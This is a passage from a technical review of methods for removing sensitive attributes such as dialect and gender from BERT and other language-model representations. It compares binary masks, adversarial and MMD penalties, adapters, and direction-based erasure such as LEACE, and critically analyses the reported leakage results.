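Masks beat both alternatives on both measures when the correlation was strong. When it was moderate, they scored a fraction of a point lower on average but 3.7 points higher than adversarial training in the worst group. With no correlation, they were slightly worse than both alternatives on both measures.

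It therefore makes sense to check how skewed a dataset is before using masks. The original reviews are about as skewed as the moderate setting, so masks would probably help with them. In the original tweets, the attributes are much closer to uncorrelated, so masks could help the worst group only slightly or not at all. This test did not measure leakage, so how much masks leak after training on mildly skewed data is unknown.

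### Number of layers and size of the margin

Zhang and colleagues tested weight masks on film reviews with different numbers of masked blocks and different margins in the triplet loss. The main experiments used 6 masked blocks and a margin of 2.

| Setting | Sentiment | Genre leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Last 3 blocks | 86.3 | 73.5 |
| Last 6 blocks | 88.0 | 72.0 |
| Last 9 blocks | 88.0 | 72.8 |
| All 12 blocks | 87.5 | 72.3 |
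| Margin 0.5 | 83.8 | 74.8 |
| Margin 1 | 86.3 | 73.0 |
| Margin 2 | 88.0 | 72.0 |
| Margin 5 | 87.8 | 70.3 |

Masking all twelve blocks instead of six doubles the number of weights the method can switch off, but leakage changed by only a fraction of a percentage point. A shortage of weights to mask is therefore unlikely to explain why leakage stayed above 70%.

The margin had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 lowered leakage at each step, by 4.5 points in all, and sentiment accuracy was only 0.2 points lower at a margin of 5 than at 2. Leakage fell to 70.3%, which means the masks had removed 36% of the untuned encoder's above-chance accuracy. A larger margin might do better, since leakage was still falling at the largest one tested. But raising the margin from 2 to 5 lowered leakage by 1.7 points, which does not suggest that it would approach 50%.

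### Syntax and meaning

The third experiment uses no class labels and trains the masks on triplets alone. Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting vectors on four tasks. Two depend mainly on meaning: detecting whether a sentence contains a particular word, and rating how similar two sentences are. The other two depend more on syntax: predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, and identifying the types of its main constituents.

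A good syntax vector should do well on the last two tasks, which test syntax, and badly on the first two, which test meaning. The masked syntax vectors beat both ordinary BERT vectors and the competing methods on the syntax tasks, and did considerably worse than ordinary BERT vectors on the meaning tasks. One competing method fine-tuned BERT with the same triplet loss and could change every weight, so the masks' advantage on the syntax tasks is some evidence for freezing the encoder.

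The learned mask for meaning switched off fewer weights in the upper layers, and the mask for syntax tended to keep weights in the lower ones. This agrees with earlier findings that BERT processes syntax before meaning.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether much smaller parts of BERT would be enough. They first fine-tuned BERT with the same loss as for the masks, then deleted the weights closest to zero (between 20% and 95% of them, depending on the run), and finally trained masks that started from what remained. Even when they deleted most of the weights, the meaning vectors did comparatively well on the meaning tasks and comparatively poorly on the syntax tasks.

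This variant fine-tunes BERT's weights before masking, so it is not a pure masking method and loses the advantages of a frozen encoder. The whole third experiment is also weaker evidence about removal than the other two. Its results appear as differences in charts, and a probe trained to recover meaning might still succeed even when performance on a task such as sentence similarity is poor.

### Whose race, or which dialect?

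Zhang and colleagues state that their tweets come with self-reported information about the writers, and that they kept the writers who reported being Black or white. The source of the tweets does not support this. Founta and colleagues collected them from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in 2017 and recorded properties of the tweet and the account, such as hashtags, language and account age. They mention no survey of the writers. They give demographic details only for the annotators, and those details do not include race.

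The released files support the same conclusion. According to the repository entry *Restricted Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020), the file with the texts contains each tweet, its majority label and the number of votes for that label. The dataset's creators shuffled the tweets so that nobody could match them to tweet identifiers, and they require users to promise not to identify anyone. A researcher using this file would have to infer race from the words.

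Hauzenberger and colleagues write that this is what happened. They list Zhang and colleagues among earlier studies that took their labels from a probabilistic model. Hauzenberger and colleagues got their own dialect labels this way, as did Sap and colleagues.

The mix-up may have come from Sap and colleagues, who also used self-reported race, but in a separate collection of tweets by 4,132 survey participants. In that collection, the model's estimate for a tweet had a correlation of only 0.21 with the participant's self-reported race, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in race.

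The leakage scores are also evidence that the labels were inferred. Recovering users' self-reported race from single tweets 93% of the time would be very surprising, given how weakly dialect and race are related in the survey data. Recovering a label that a model computed from the words of the same tweet is much easier. Hauzenberger and colleagues, who certainly used inferred labels, got the same 93.0% from fine-tuned BERT. The "race" in these results is therefore very likely dialect as estimated by a word-based model.

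The correction changes little for a platform that wants its toxicity classifier to rely less on dialect, but it matters more to a data holder who has promised that nobody can infer an author's race. The scores of 76.8% before masking and 59.8% after it don't measure how well race can be inferred, and leakage of race could be much lower in both cases.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The probe is the most serious limitation, because a stronger one can recover much more information, as it did from the face vectors that He and colleagues tested. Nobody knows how far 59.8% would rise with a larger probe or several different ones. Hauzenberger and colleagues used a somewhat stronger test, training five two-layer probes on each model and reporting the best result.

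Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues give one number per method, with no spread across repeated runs, and do not state the size of their test sets. If the test set had 1,000 reviews, sampling error alone could easily produce the 2.5-point difference in genre leakage between untuned BERT and unit masks, so the 8% reduction may not be real. The 17-point difference between untuned BERT and weight masks on tweets is far too large to explain this way.

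Their own results give some idea of how much scores can vary between runs. The main experiment and the worst-group test appear to use the same strong-correlation setting, yet fine-tuned BERT scored 84.3% on sentiment in one and 87.5% in the other. On the tweets, Hauzenberger and colleagues ran each experiment five times and found standard deviations in leakage of up to 4.1 points. The 3.7-point difference between weight masks and unit masks on race is within that range. The ranking of the two kinds of mask is more convincing because it was the same in all three comparisons.

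For untuned BERT, genre accuracy and genre leakage are both 81.5%, and sentiment accuracy and sentiment leakage are both 82.3%. These should be different measurements, since the target classifier was trained on the skewed set and the probe on the balanced one. An exact match for both attributes suggests that the table lists one measurement as both accuracy and leakage. If that measurement came from the skewed set, a probe trained on the balanced set might have scored higher, and the masks would have removed a larger share of the leakage than calculated above.

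It is also unclear what reduced the leakage. The masks were trained on triplets, each containing at least one text from a rare combination, such as a positive review of a horror film. The fine-tuned model was trained on such texts only as often as they occurred in its training set. Some of the masks' advantage may therefore come from training on rare combinations more often, which would also explain why the advantage vanished in the worst-group test once the training set was balanced. For reviews and tweets, Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune BERT with the same triplets, train masks without the overlap penalty, or try random masks. Any of these would have helped separate the effect of masking from that of the training signal.

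### Later work

All of these results come from 2021 experiments on BERT, which was then three years old. Nobody appears to have published a replication on a newer encoder, so it is unclear whether larger or differently trained encoders would leak more or less under the same masks.

The closest later study also used BERT. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) want a classifier that detects dementia from speech transcripts without relying on the speaker's gender. In one of their two methods, they fine-tune two copies of BERT, one to predict dementia and the other to predict gender, and record how much each weight changes. They then take the weights that changed most in the gender model and set some or all of them to zero in the dementia model. They can restrict this to weights that also changed a lot in the dementia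 model, or to those that did not.

This procedure needs only two ordinary training runs, without triplets or an overlap penalty. It reduced the differences between women and men in false positive rates and in predicted probabilities of dementia, but made detection slightly worse. It also edits a fine-tuned model instead of a frozen one, and the data are small, with 290 participants in one collection and 70 in the other. Like the error rates for toxicity, the false positive rates and predicted probabilities describe a classifier's decisions. They support masking as a way to make a model rely less on gender, but they don't show how well a new probe could recover gender from the model's vectors.

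## Adding an explicit removal objective

The loss that Zhang and colleagues used does not penalise a toxicity vector for revealing dialect, so the obvious remedy is to add a term that does. This term measures how much the current vectors reveal about the sensitive attribute, and training the mask reduces it together with the task loss. The term can come from a classifier that predicts the attribute, or from a direct comparison of the two groups' vectors. Most of the leakage figures for this approach were measured on small modules other than binary masks.

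### Training against a classifier

The adversary's loss, adv, is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct dialect. Each training step updates the adversary's weights q and the mask's scores S:

q ← q − η × ∂adv/∂q

S ← S − η × (∂task/∂M − λ × ∂adv/∂M)

The minus sign before λ is the gradient reversal, and λ sets how much hiding dialect counts relative to the task.

This penalty distinguishes between masks that have the same triplet loss. Suppose the earlier encoder has the units 5a, b, a and 5b, where a and b are independent and their values are equally common. The masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have a triplet loss of zero for attribute a, although the first reveals b completely. An adversary trained to predict b from the first mask's vectors reaches a loss near 0. With the second mask it can only guess, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting λ times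 the adversary's loss therefore gives the second mask a lower total loss.

The penalty can't produce a clean mask if none exists. With the earlier units 5a + b and a + 5b, a mask can defeat the adversary only by switching both off. A module that can change weights could instead subtract a fifth of the second unit from the first, which leaves 4.8a.

A high adversary loss also does not prove that the dialect information has been removed. An adversary that is always wrong has a very high loss, but reversing its answers gives the correct dialect every time. A test with a new classifier is therefore still necessary.

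### Matching the groups' distributions

The alternative, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), needs no adversary. It applies a function φ to every vector and compares the two groups' averages:

mmd = ‖mean(φ(z) | A = 1) − mean(φ(z) | A = 0)‖²

If φ leaves the vectors unchanged, this is the squared distance between the group averages, and reducing it to zero achieves only linear guardedness. A richer φ also detects other differences. In practice nobody has to compute φ, because the same quantity follows from similarities between pairs of vectors:

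mmd = mean k(z₁, z₁′) + mean k(z₀, z₀′) − 2 × mean k(z₁, z₀)

Here z₁ and z₁′ are independent draws from one group, z₀ and z₀′ from the other, and k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/(2σ²)) is a Gaussian kernel of width σ. With this kernel, the population value is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

A linear penalty is zero for the earlier unit that is −1 or +1 with equal probability in one dialect and always 0 in the other. With σ = 1, the mean kernel values are 0.568 within the first dialect, 1 within the second and 0.607 between the two, so MMD is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35. With σ = 10, it falls to 0.00007, because a very wide kernel responds to little besides the averages. Hauzenberger and colleagues therefore combined several Gaussian kernels. Their estimates were still noisy, because batches contained 64 texts and each step compared two small samples of 768-unit vectors.

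### Sparse changes to the weights

Hauzenberger and colleagues tried both penalties on what they call debiasing subnetworks. If θ stands for BERT's weights, the vector for a text x is

z = f(x; θ + m ∘ w)

where w holds a learned change for each weight and m holds a hard concrete gate that lets the change through or blocks it. Leaving out m ∘ w restores the original model.

A binary mask is the special case in which every nonzero change equals −θ, which sets the weight to zero. These subnetworks can also enlarge a weight, shrink it or flip its sign, so they alter the encoder's computation as well as select parts of it. Their success is therefore not direct evidence about binary masks.

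The loss for a subnetwork combines the task loss, the removal penalty, and a sparsity penalty on open gates. After a first phase of training, Hauzenberger and colleagues kept only the largest changes to BERT's weights, affecting at most 1% of them, and trained those weights further on the task and the removal penalty.

They trained the subnetwork on two schedules. In the post-hoc version, they fine-tuned BERT on the task, froze it together with its task classifier, and then trained the subnetwork. In the parallel version, they updated BERT on the task and then updated the subnetwork in every batch, so BERT kept changing. Only the post-hoc version works on a finished model, and its frozen weights are fine-tuned rather than the original pretrained ones.

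The first test used about 430,000 short biographies, with occupation as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. The second used about 62,000 of the tweets that Founta and colleagues collected, with four categories (hateful, abusive, spam or none) as the target and inferred dialect as the sensitive attribute. Leakage is the balanced accuracy of the best of five two-layer probes, averaged over five runs. All rows except the first use an adversary.

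| Method | Occupation | Gender leakage | Tweet category | Dialect leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 84.1 | 67.2 | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| Fine-tuned with penalty | 84.2 | 56.9 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| One sparse change for task and removal | 84.5 | 62.4 | 81.6 | 66.8 |
| Subnetwork, post-hoc | 84.5 | 61.6 | 81.3 | 66.0 |
| Subnetwork, parallel | 84.2 | 53.7 | 81.2 | 75.4 |

The post-hoc subnetwork removed a third of the above-chance accuracy for gender and 63% for dialect, while task accuracy changed by less than a point. Parallel training removed much more for gender and much less for dialect. Hauzenberger and colleagues urge caution about the results on the tweets, where the parallel version's leakage had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and suspect the dataset is too small for so many trainable weights.

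The third row is the closest to a frozen pretrained encoder. BERT kept its original weights, and a single sparse set of changes learned both the task and the removal. Without the penalty, the same kind of module leaked 68.9% for gender and 93.2% for dialect. The penalty alone therefore lowered leakage by 6.5 points for gender and 26.4 for dialect, which is the cleanest evidence in the study that an explicit objective works.

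MMD was far less effective on the tweets. The post-hoc subnetwork still leaked 91.1%, barely less than the fine-tuned model. Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest that MMD works poorly because the attribute has more than two labels, but they describe using only two dialects. On the biographies, leakage with MMD was 64.5% after post-hoc training and 58.8% after parallel training, again worse than with the adversary.

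Two features of the test may make leakage look too low. The adversaries had the same two-layer design as the probes, so the subnetworks were tested with the same kind of classifier they had been trained against. Hauzenberger and colleagues also balanced the genders within each occupation, but only in the training set. If the probes were trained on that set too, as seems likely, they would not have learned to use occupation to predict gender, although a recipient could.

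### Two attributes at once

A third dataset of about 200,000 tweets has labels for the author's gender and for five age groups, so chance is 50% for gender and 20% for age. The target is whether the tweet mentions another user. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained subnetworks for one attribute, trained others for both together, and also added two separately trained subnetworks to the same BERT, as θ + m₁ ∘ w₁ + m₂ ∘ w₂. These are the results with an adversary:

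| Method | Mention | Gender leakage | Age leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 93.5 | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| Post-hoc, gender only | 93.7 | 57.0 | 45.4 |
| Post-hoc, age only | 93.7 | 63.7 | 31.7 |
| Post-hoc, two subnetworks added | 92.3 | 57.7 | 32.0 |
| Post-hoc, one subnetwork for both | 93.6 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| Parallel, gender only | 93.5 | 53.0 | 32.2 |
| Parallel, age only | 93.5 | 53.8 | 30.1 |
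| Parallel, two subnetworks added | 93.5 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| Parallel, one subnetwork for both | 93.8 | 52.3 | 28.3 |

Adding two post-hoc subnetworks removed each attribute almost as well as using that attribute's subnetwork alone, but lowered task accuracy by 1.4 points. The training doesn't guarantee this result, since the two subnetworks were never used together during training. Training one subnetwork for both attributes gave lower leakage, but then a user can't turn off the removal of one attribute while still removing the other.

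Removing gender also reduced age leakage, and removing age reduced gender leakage. Hauzenberger and colleagues take this as a sign that the two attributes are correlated in the data. The post-hoc results support this interpretation better than the parallel results, because in parallel training BERT and the task classifier were changing too. Alternatively, each subnetwork may discard information about a text's author in general, since detecting mentions needs little of it.

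MMD did nearly as well as the adversary here when one subnetwork learned both attributes in parallel, leaving 52.7% for gender and 29.4% for age. MMD therefore does not always fail as it did on the dialect data.

The subnetworks from parallel training were very small. The gender subnetwork changed 0.01% of BERT's weights on this dataset, or about 11,000, and 0.27% on the biographies. The dialect subnetwork changed 0.18%. The age subnetwork changed the full 1% that the method allowed, and might have changed more with a higher limit. The changes for age and dialect were concentrated in the upper blocks, while those for gender in the biographies were densest in the lower ones. Subnetworks from different random starting points changed largely different weights, so these results don't show where gender or dialect is located inside BERT.

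### Binary masks with an added objective

Two studies add an explicit objective to true binary masks. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) freezes a fine-tuned BERT and learns which of its weights to switch off in order to suppress shortcuts, not to hide sensitive attributes. For example, a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another may output "yes" whenever the two share many words, or "no" whenever the second contains "not".

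Their objective uses a deliberately weak model in place of an adversary. They trained it on only 2,000 examples, or gave it only two layers, on the assumption that such a model learns little except shortcuts. The mask's loss then gives less weight to examples that the weak model finds easy. The table shows accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs and on two sets of pairs where a shortcut gives the wrong answer:

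| Model | Ordinary pairs | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 84.4 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.2 | 64.2 | 77.9 |
| Mask, weak model with few examples | 81.9 | 68.7 | 75.6 |
| All weights retrained, same weak model | 81.0 | 67.1 | 74.8 |
| Mask, weak model that sees only the second sentence | 82.9 | 64.3 | 79.0 |

Masking with an ordinary loss gave about a third of the improvement on word overlap, so most of it came from the added objective. In a second task, recognising paraphrases, masking alone made the model rely more on the shortcut. The objective's benefit was also specific to the shortcut it targeted. The mask that helped most with overlap lost almost three points on negation, where the only mask that helped was one trained using a weak model that relied on the second sentence. Meissner and colleagues measured the model's answers but did not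 test for leakage, so the masked BERT may still encode how many words two sentences share.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor that works with sensitive attributes. It freezes a trained network and learns a binary mask over the hidden units, using a straight-through estimator. An auxiliary classifier predicts the sensitive attribute from the masked vector, and the loss penalises the mutual information between its predictions and the true labels. This avoids one weakness of gradient reversal, which can reward predictions that are always wrong. Such predictions have high mutual information with the true labels, so they incur the full penalty.

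They argue that this quantity would be an upper bound on what the task classifier can use if the auxiliary classifier were perfect. But their auxiliary classifier has only one layer, so the penalty gives no assurance about non-linear probes.

In one test, BERT classified comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the unwanted attribute was whether a comment contained a sensitive element. The mask raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.6% to 80.4% when De Moura Matos and colleagues used an unbiased validation set to choose the best mask. When they used the mask from the end of training instead, accuracy in that group was 67.9%.

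In one experiment on handwritten digits, the background colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. The experiment separates the effects of the two parts of the loss, which are the extra weight given to images whose colour doesn't match and the information penalty.

| Loss for the mask | Accuracy on unbiased images | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 91.9 | 5.8 |
| Reweighting only | 96.0 | 18.5 |
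| Information penalty only | 91.1 | 18.7 |
| Both | 96.1 | 20.9 |

Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from reweighting. De Moura Matos and colleagues read the extra sparsity from the penalty as a sign that the network keeps less information about colour, but confirming that would require a new probe. The result also strengthens the suspicion that the masks of Zhang and colleagues worked partly because the triplets used rare combinations more often. As its creators acknowledge, the method also fails if the trained network contains no unbiased part.

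### Adapters and adjustable gates

Adapters are small networks inserted into a frozen encoder. In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) trained one adapter for the task and, for each sensitive attribute, another adapter against an adversary. They then froze all the adapters and trained a fusion layer that combines their outputs as a weighted sum. BERT keeps its pretrained weights, and bypassing the fusion layer gives the unprotected vector. This makes the method flexible, but the modules are less compact than a sparse subnetwork. They had 24.8 million trainable parameters, almost a quarter as many as BERT.

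On the tweets with two attributes, the combined adapters reduced leakage to 51.6% for gender and 22.0% for age, both close to chance. Fine-tuning all of BERT against both adversaries gave similar leakage for gender but 27.4% for age, with large differences between runs.

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replaced the on-off choice with a dial. After each block of the encoder, a small network computes a number r for every unit, and the unit is multiplied by

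gate = 1 − log₂(1 + ω) / (1 + e^r)

The user sets ω between 0 and 1. At 0, every gate is 1 and the module has no effect. For a unit with r = −2, the gate is 0.48 when ω is 0.5 and 0.12 when ω is 1. Masoudian and colleagues trained the gates only at ω = 1, yet leakage fell steadily as they raised ω. A gate never reaches exactly zero, so it weakens a unit without removing it completely. They also trained the encoder on the task, so their experiments don't test the method on a frozen encoder.

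They also checked whether less leakage meant fairer decisions, by comparing how often the classifier correctly recognised each category in the two groups. The gap between the groups shrank slightly for the biographies and the hate-speech tweets, but overall it did not reliably shrink as leakage fell, so anyone who needs equal error rates has to measure them separately.

Later work still uses small removable modules but seldom measures leakage. *Open-DeBias* (2025) trains a fusion layer and one adapter for each of five social bias categories on top of a frozen language model. *Acmite* (2026) switches on its adapter when an input is similar enough to known stereotypes. Both aim to reduce biased answers. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) is closer to masking because it learns a gate over a small set of concept units while the toxicity classifier stays frozen. The gate nearly halved the average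 change in the classifier's output when one identity term replaced another, but the paper warns against concluding that bias was eliminated.

Adding an adversary doesn't always help. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell et al., 2025) considers a developer who isn't allowed to see the sensitive labels and a compliance officer who holds them. The two exchange only small weight changes to a frozen image encoder. Adversarial training lowered accuracy at recognising smiles from 93.0% to 90.1%, and precision at detecting baldness from 57.5% to 30.4%. Differences between men and women narrowed on some measures and widened on others.

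Kamalaruban and colleagues had better results with a penalty meant to keep the task's weight changes orthogonal to those that predict gender. However, the penalty as printed is smallest when the two sets of changes are aligned, so it is unclear what produced the improvement.

### Gains, costs and comparisons

An added objective can also help when simple deletion fails. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) deleted units for gender-linked concepts and retrained the classifier on the rest, but gender then appeared to leak in a different way. Adversarial training gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy, though accuracy fell by 0.7% to 1.3%.

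Adding a removal objective mainly complicates training. It requires sensitive labels, as the triplets did, and a choice of λ. The module also takes longer to train. Hauzenberger and colleagues used 30 passes over the data for subnetworks, compared with 20 for ordinary fine-tuning.

It is tempting to rank the methods by their leakage figures. Three of the studies share several authors, datasets and the same basic design of probe, yet even their results don't line up:

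| Method | Reported probe score | Gender, before and after | Dialect, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc subnetwork (Hauzenberger et al.) | Best of five | 67.2, 61.6 | 93.0, 66.0 |
| Fused adapters (Kumar et al.) | Best of five | 67.2, 58.9 | 95.9, 73.5 |
| Gates at full strength (Masoudian et al.) | Average of five | 67.3, 58.7 | 92.9, 67.5 |

The average of five scores is never higher than the best of them, so the gates have an advantage in this table. There is a larger discrepancy in the results for a projection method that Hauzenberger and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both ran on the tweets. Both report 71.6% task accuracy, but one group found dialect leakage of 50.2%, which would suggest complete removal, and the other found 69.9%, which would suggest substantial leakage.

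Stronger probes can also change how methods rank. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tested compressed face images with a standard probe and then with a larger one trained ten times as long. The two methods it compared were level under the standard probe, but with the larger one, measured leakage rose from 0.552 to 0.571 for an adversarially trained model and fell to 0.535 for the paper's own method. Part of that fall came from the larger probe overfitting. Taking the highest score from several kinds of probe, as *TEMPER* (2026) does for face recognition, is therefore safer than relying on the largest probe.

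Zhang and colleagues measured 59.8% leakage for weight masks trained without a removal objective, and Hauzenberger and colleagues measured 66.0% for subnetworks trained with one. The lower figure is not evidence that the masks work better, because the tests differed. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller probe, balanced test data and two toxicity classes, while Hauzenberger and colleagues used the best of five probes, data in natural proportions and four classes. Training the same binary masks with λ at zero and above zero, then testing both with the same new probes, would show whether the removal objective reduces leakage, but none of these studies has done this.

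## Masking units compared with removing directions

A mask on units works best when the sensitive attribute is encoded in particular units that encode little else. But an encoder may store the attribute along a direction, a weighted combination of many units that also encode other attributes. The natural tool is then a projection, which subtracts from every vector its component along that direction. This changes many units slightly, without necessarily setting any of them to zero.

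Let d be 1 for one dialect and −1 for the other, and let t be 1 for toxic tweets and −1 for the rest. Suppose two units hold 3d + t and 3d − t:

| d | t | Both units | Second unit deleted | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (4, 2) | (4, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | −1 | (2, 4) | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−2, −4) | (−2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−4, −2) | (−4, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The sum of the two units is 6d, which encodes dialect, and their difference is 2t, which encodes toxicity. If a mask deletes either unit, the sign of the remaining one still gives the dialect every time. The projection subtracts the average of the two units, 3d, from both, leaving (t, −t), which still gives toxicity but no longer reveals dialect.

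A projection is a mask in different coordinates. Replacing the two units with their sum and difference, switching off the sum and converting back gives the same result. A unit mask is the special case in which the only directions available are the units themselves, and how much this restriction matters depends on the encoder. Earlier evidence is mixed. De Cao and colleagues could usually reverse a model's choice of verb form by overwriting five units, but deleting a fifth of CLIP's dimensions left about four fifths of the gender bias in image search.

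### Swapping units or directions inside a language model

*RAVEL* compares the two approaches on Llama2-7B, a language model with 4,096 units in the vector it passes from layer to layer. The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, each with at least four attributes. It includes 3,552 cities, whose attributes include country, continent and language.

The test is an interchange. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter replaces part of its internal vector for Paris with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part carries the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". The same replacement in a prompt about the language people speak in Paris should leave the answer at "French". Two scores summarise many such trials:

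Cause = share of prompts about the chosen attribute where the answer changes to the other entity's value

Iso = share of prompts about the remaining attributes where the answer stays the same

The final score is the average of the two. For a mask, training decides which units to swap. For directions, training learns a rotation of the vector and swaps the first few coordinates of the rotated version. The basic form of each method trains only for Cause, and an extended form, trained on several attributes, adds a loss for Iso. The table shows scores out of 100 on entities absent from training and on prompt wordings absent from training:

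| What is swapped | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Units chosen by a mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Units, trained on several attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Rotated directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Rotated directions, trained on several attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| Directions found with a linear adversary | 48.8 | 50.9 |

Swapping the whole vector changes every attribute at once, so even a perfect Cause score would bring the average to only about 50. Masks score higher than this, and rotated directions score 4 to 12 points higher than masks under the same kind of training. The best directions took up only about 4% of the vector's dimensions.

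The method in the last row also removes directions, but it did worse than a plain mask on new entities. It finds its directions by training against a linear classifier instead of with interchanges, so the training signal matters as well as the choice between units and directions. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from each method's best layer, chosen by test score.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any supervised method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude changed together. Iso for the country directions also rose with depth, from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a method that fails at one layer may succeed at a later one.

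An interchange shows which parts of the vector the model uses for its answer, but it does not measure leakage. After a swap changes the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia", the untouched units may still contain enough information about Paris for a new classifier to predict "Europe". Anyone who receives the vectors could train that classifier, even though the model does not use that information.

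Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, repeated the comparison on newer models with part of the same benchmark. Half of their prompts asked about the swapped attribute and half about another one. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the right answer, averaged over layers:

| Attribute | Gemma-2, mask | Gemma-2, directions | Llama-3.1, mask | Llama-3.1, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
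| Continent | 66 | 75 | 68 | 75 |
| Country | 53 | 57 | 53 | 58 |
| Language | 54 | 62 | 58 | 63 |

Directions scored higher than masks in all six comparisons, and again in all six when each method used its best layer, by 2 to 14 points. Swapping the whole vector, with no selection, scored between 45 and 53, and the masks for country scored only 4 to 6 points higher than that.

On other tasks the gap could close or reverse. When Gemma-2 answered multiple-choice science questions, the best mask located the answer the model was about to give with 99% accuracy, compared with 94% for directions. For the position of the correct option in the list, directions reached 88% and the best mask 80%. Mueller and colleagues call masks on ordinary units a strong baseline, which seems fair because units are often usable, even though directions are usually better.

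### Sparse features in place of units

Another way to avoid the limits of masking individual units is to re-express the vector before masking it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that turns a vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so switching it off affects little else.

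Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, first measured how much different parts of speech share units in Gemma-2-2B. They took the 80 units with the highest average activity for each of four parts of speech and found that about 38% were common to all four. With a sparse autoencoder of about 16,000 features, the share fell to about 18%.

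They then suppressed one concept at a time, in units or in features, in two ways. Full masking sets the concept's most active units to zero. Their partial method multiplies each activation by 1 − π, where π is the estimated probability that an activation of that size came from the target concept. An activation typical of the concept nearly vanishes, and one typical of other concepts stays almost unchanged. The score is the model's loss of accuracy on the target concept minus its average loss on the others, so higher is more selective. These are two of the five datasets, with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features:

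| Suppression | News topics, units | News topics, features | Parts of speech, units | Parts of speech, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 0.096 | 0.602 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Partial | 0.347 | 0.601 | 0.224 | 0.302 |

Binary masks do not reliably work better over sparse features than over ordinary units. On Gemma-2-2B, features beat units in 38 of 40 comparisons with partial suppression but in only 19 of 40 with full masking. These comparisons covered four autoencoders and five datasets, with accuracy and confidence scored separately. Mueller and colleagues found a similar result for all-or-nothing selection on the city attributes, where masks over sparse features scored slightly below masks over ordinary units when averaged over layers.

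Full masking of units also caused the most unintended damage. On news topics it raised Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 16.9, compared with 0.4 for partial suppression. But partial suppression is better suited to controlling a model's behaviour than to hiding information, because it usually leaves a reduced value that a classifier may still be able to use. Fereidouni and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, confidence and perplexity, but did not train a new classifier on the altered vectors.

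### How LEACE removes a direction

The most exact results on how removing directions affects leakage concern linear predictors. *LEACE* proves that a linear map achieves linear guardedness exactly when it makes every covariance between the vector and the attribute zero. A unit mask multiplies each unit's covariance by 0 or 1, so it can meet this condition only by dropping every unit whose average differs between the groups. In a real sample, nearly every unit's average differs at least slightly, so a mask that met the condition exactly would leave almost no units. For a yes-or-no attribute, a projection can meet the condition by removing one direction from BERT's 768-dimensional space.

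Many projections satisfy the condition, and LEACE picks the one that changes the vectors least on average. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average vector. The formula amounts to five steps:

1. Subtract the average vector μ.
2. Multiply by W, which whitens the data: afterwards every direction has the same variance and no two units are correlated.
3. Apply P, which keeps only the part of the result that lies along directions correlated with the attribute.
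4. Undo the whitening with W⁺.
5. Subtract what is left from the original vector x.

With two groups the formula becomes simpler. Let Δ be the difference between the groups' average vectors and Σ the covariance matrix of the data. Then

r(x) = x − s(x)Δ, with s(x) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

LEACE subtracts s(x)Δ from x, where s(x) is a linear guess at the group. The formula comes from finding the smallest average squared change to each unit that removes the difference between the group means. To remove that difference, the amount subtracted from unit i must differ between the groups by Δᵢ on average. If the amount is aᵀ(x − μ), this requires aᵀΔ = Δᵢ, and the average squared change is aᵀΣa. The minimum is at a = ΔᵢΣ⁻¹Δ / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), which gives the formula above.

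Suppose one unit holds d + n and another holds n, where d is 1 or −1 as before and n is unrelated content that is 2 or −2 with equal probability. Only the first unit's average differs between the dialects. A mask deletes that unit and leaves (0, n), which gives a mean squared change of 5. LEACE uses the second unit to calculate how much of the first is due to dialect and subtracts only d. This leaves (n, n) and gives a mean squared change of 1.

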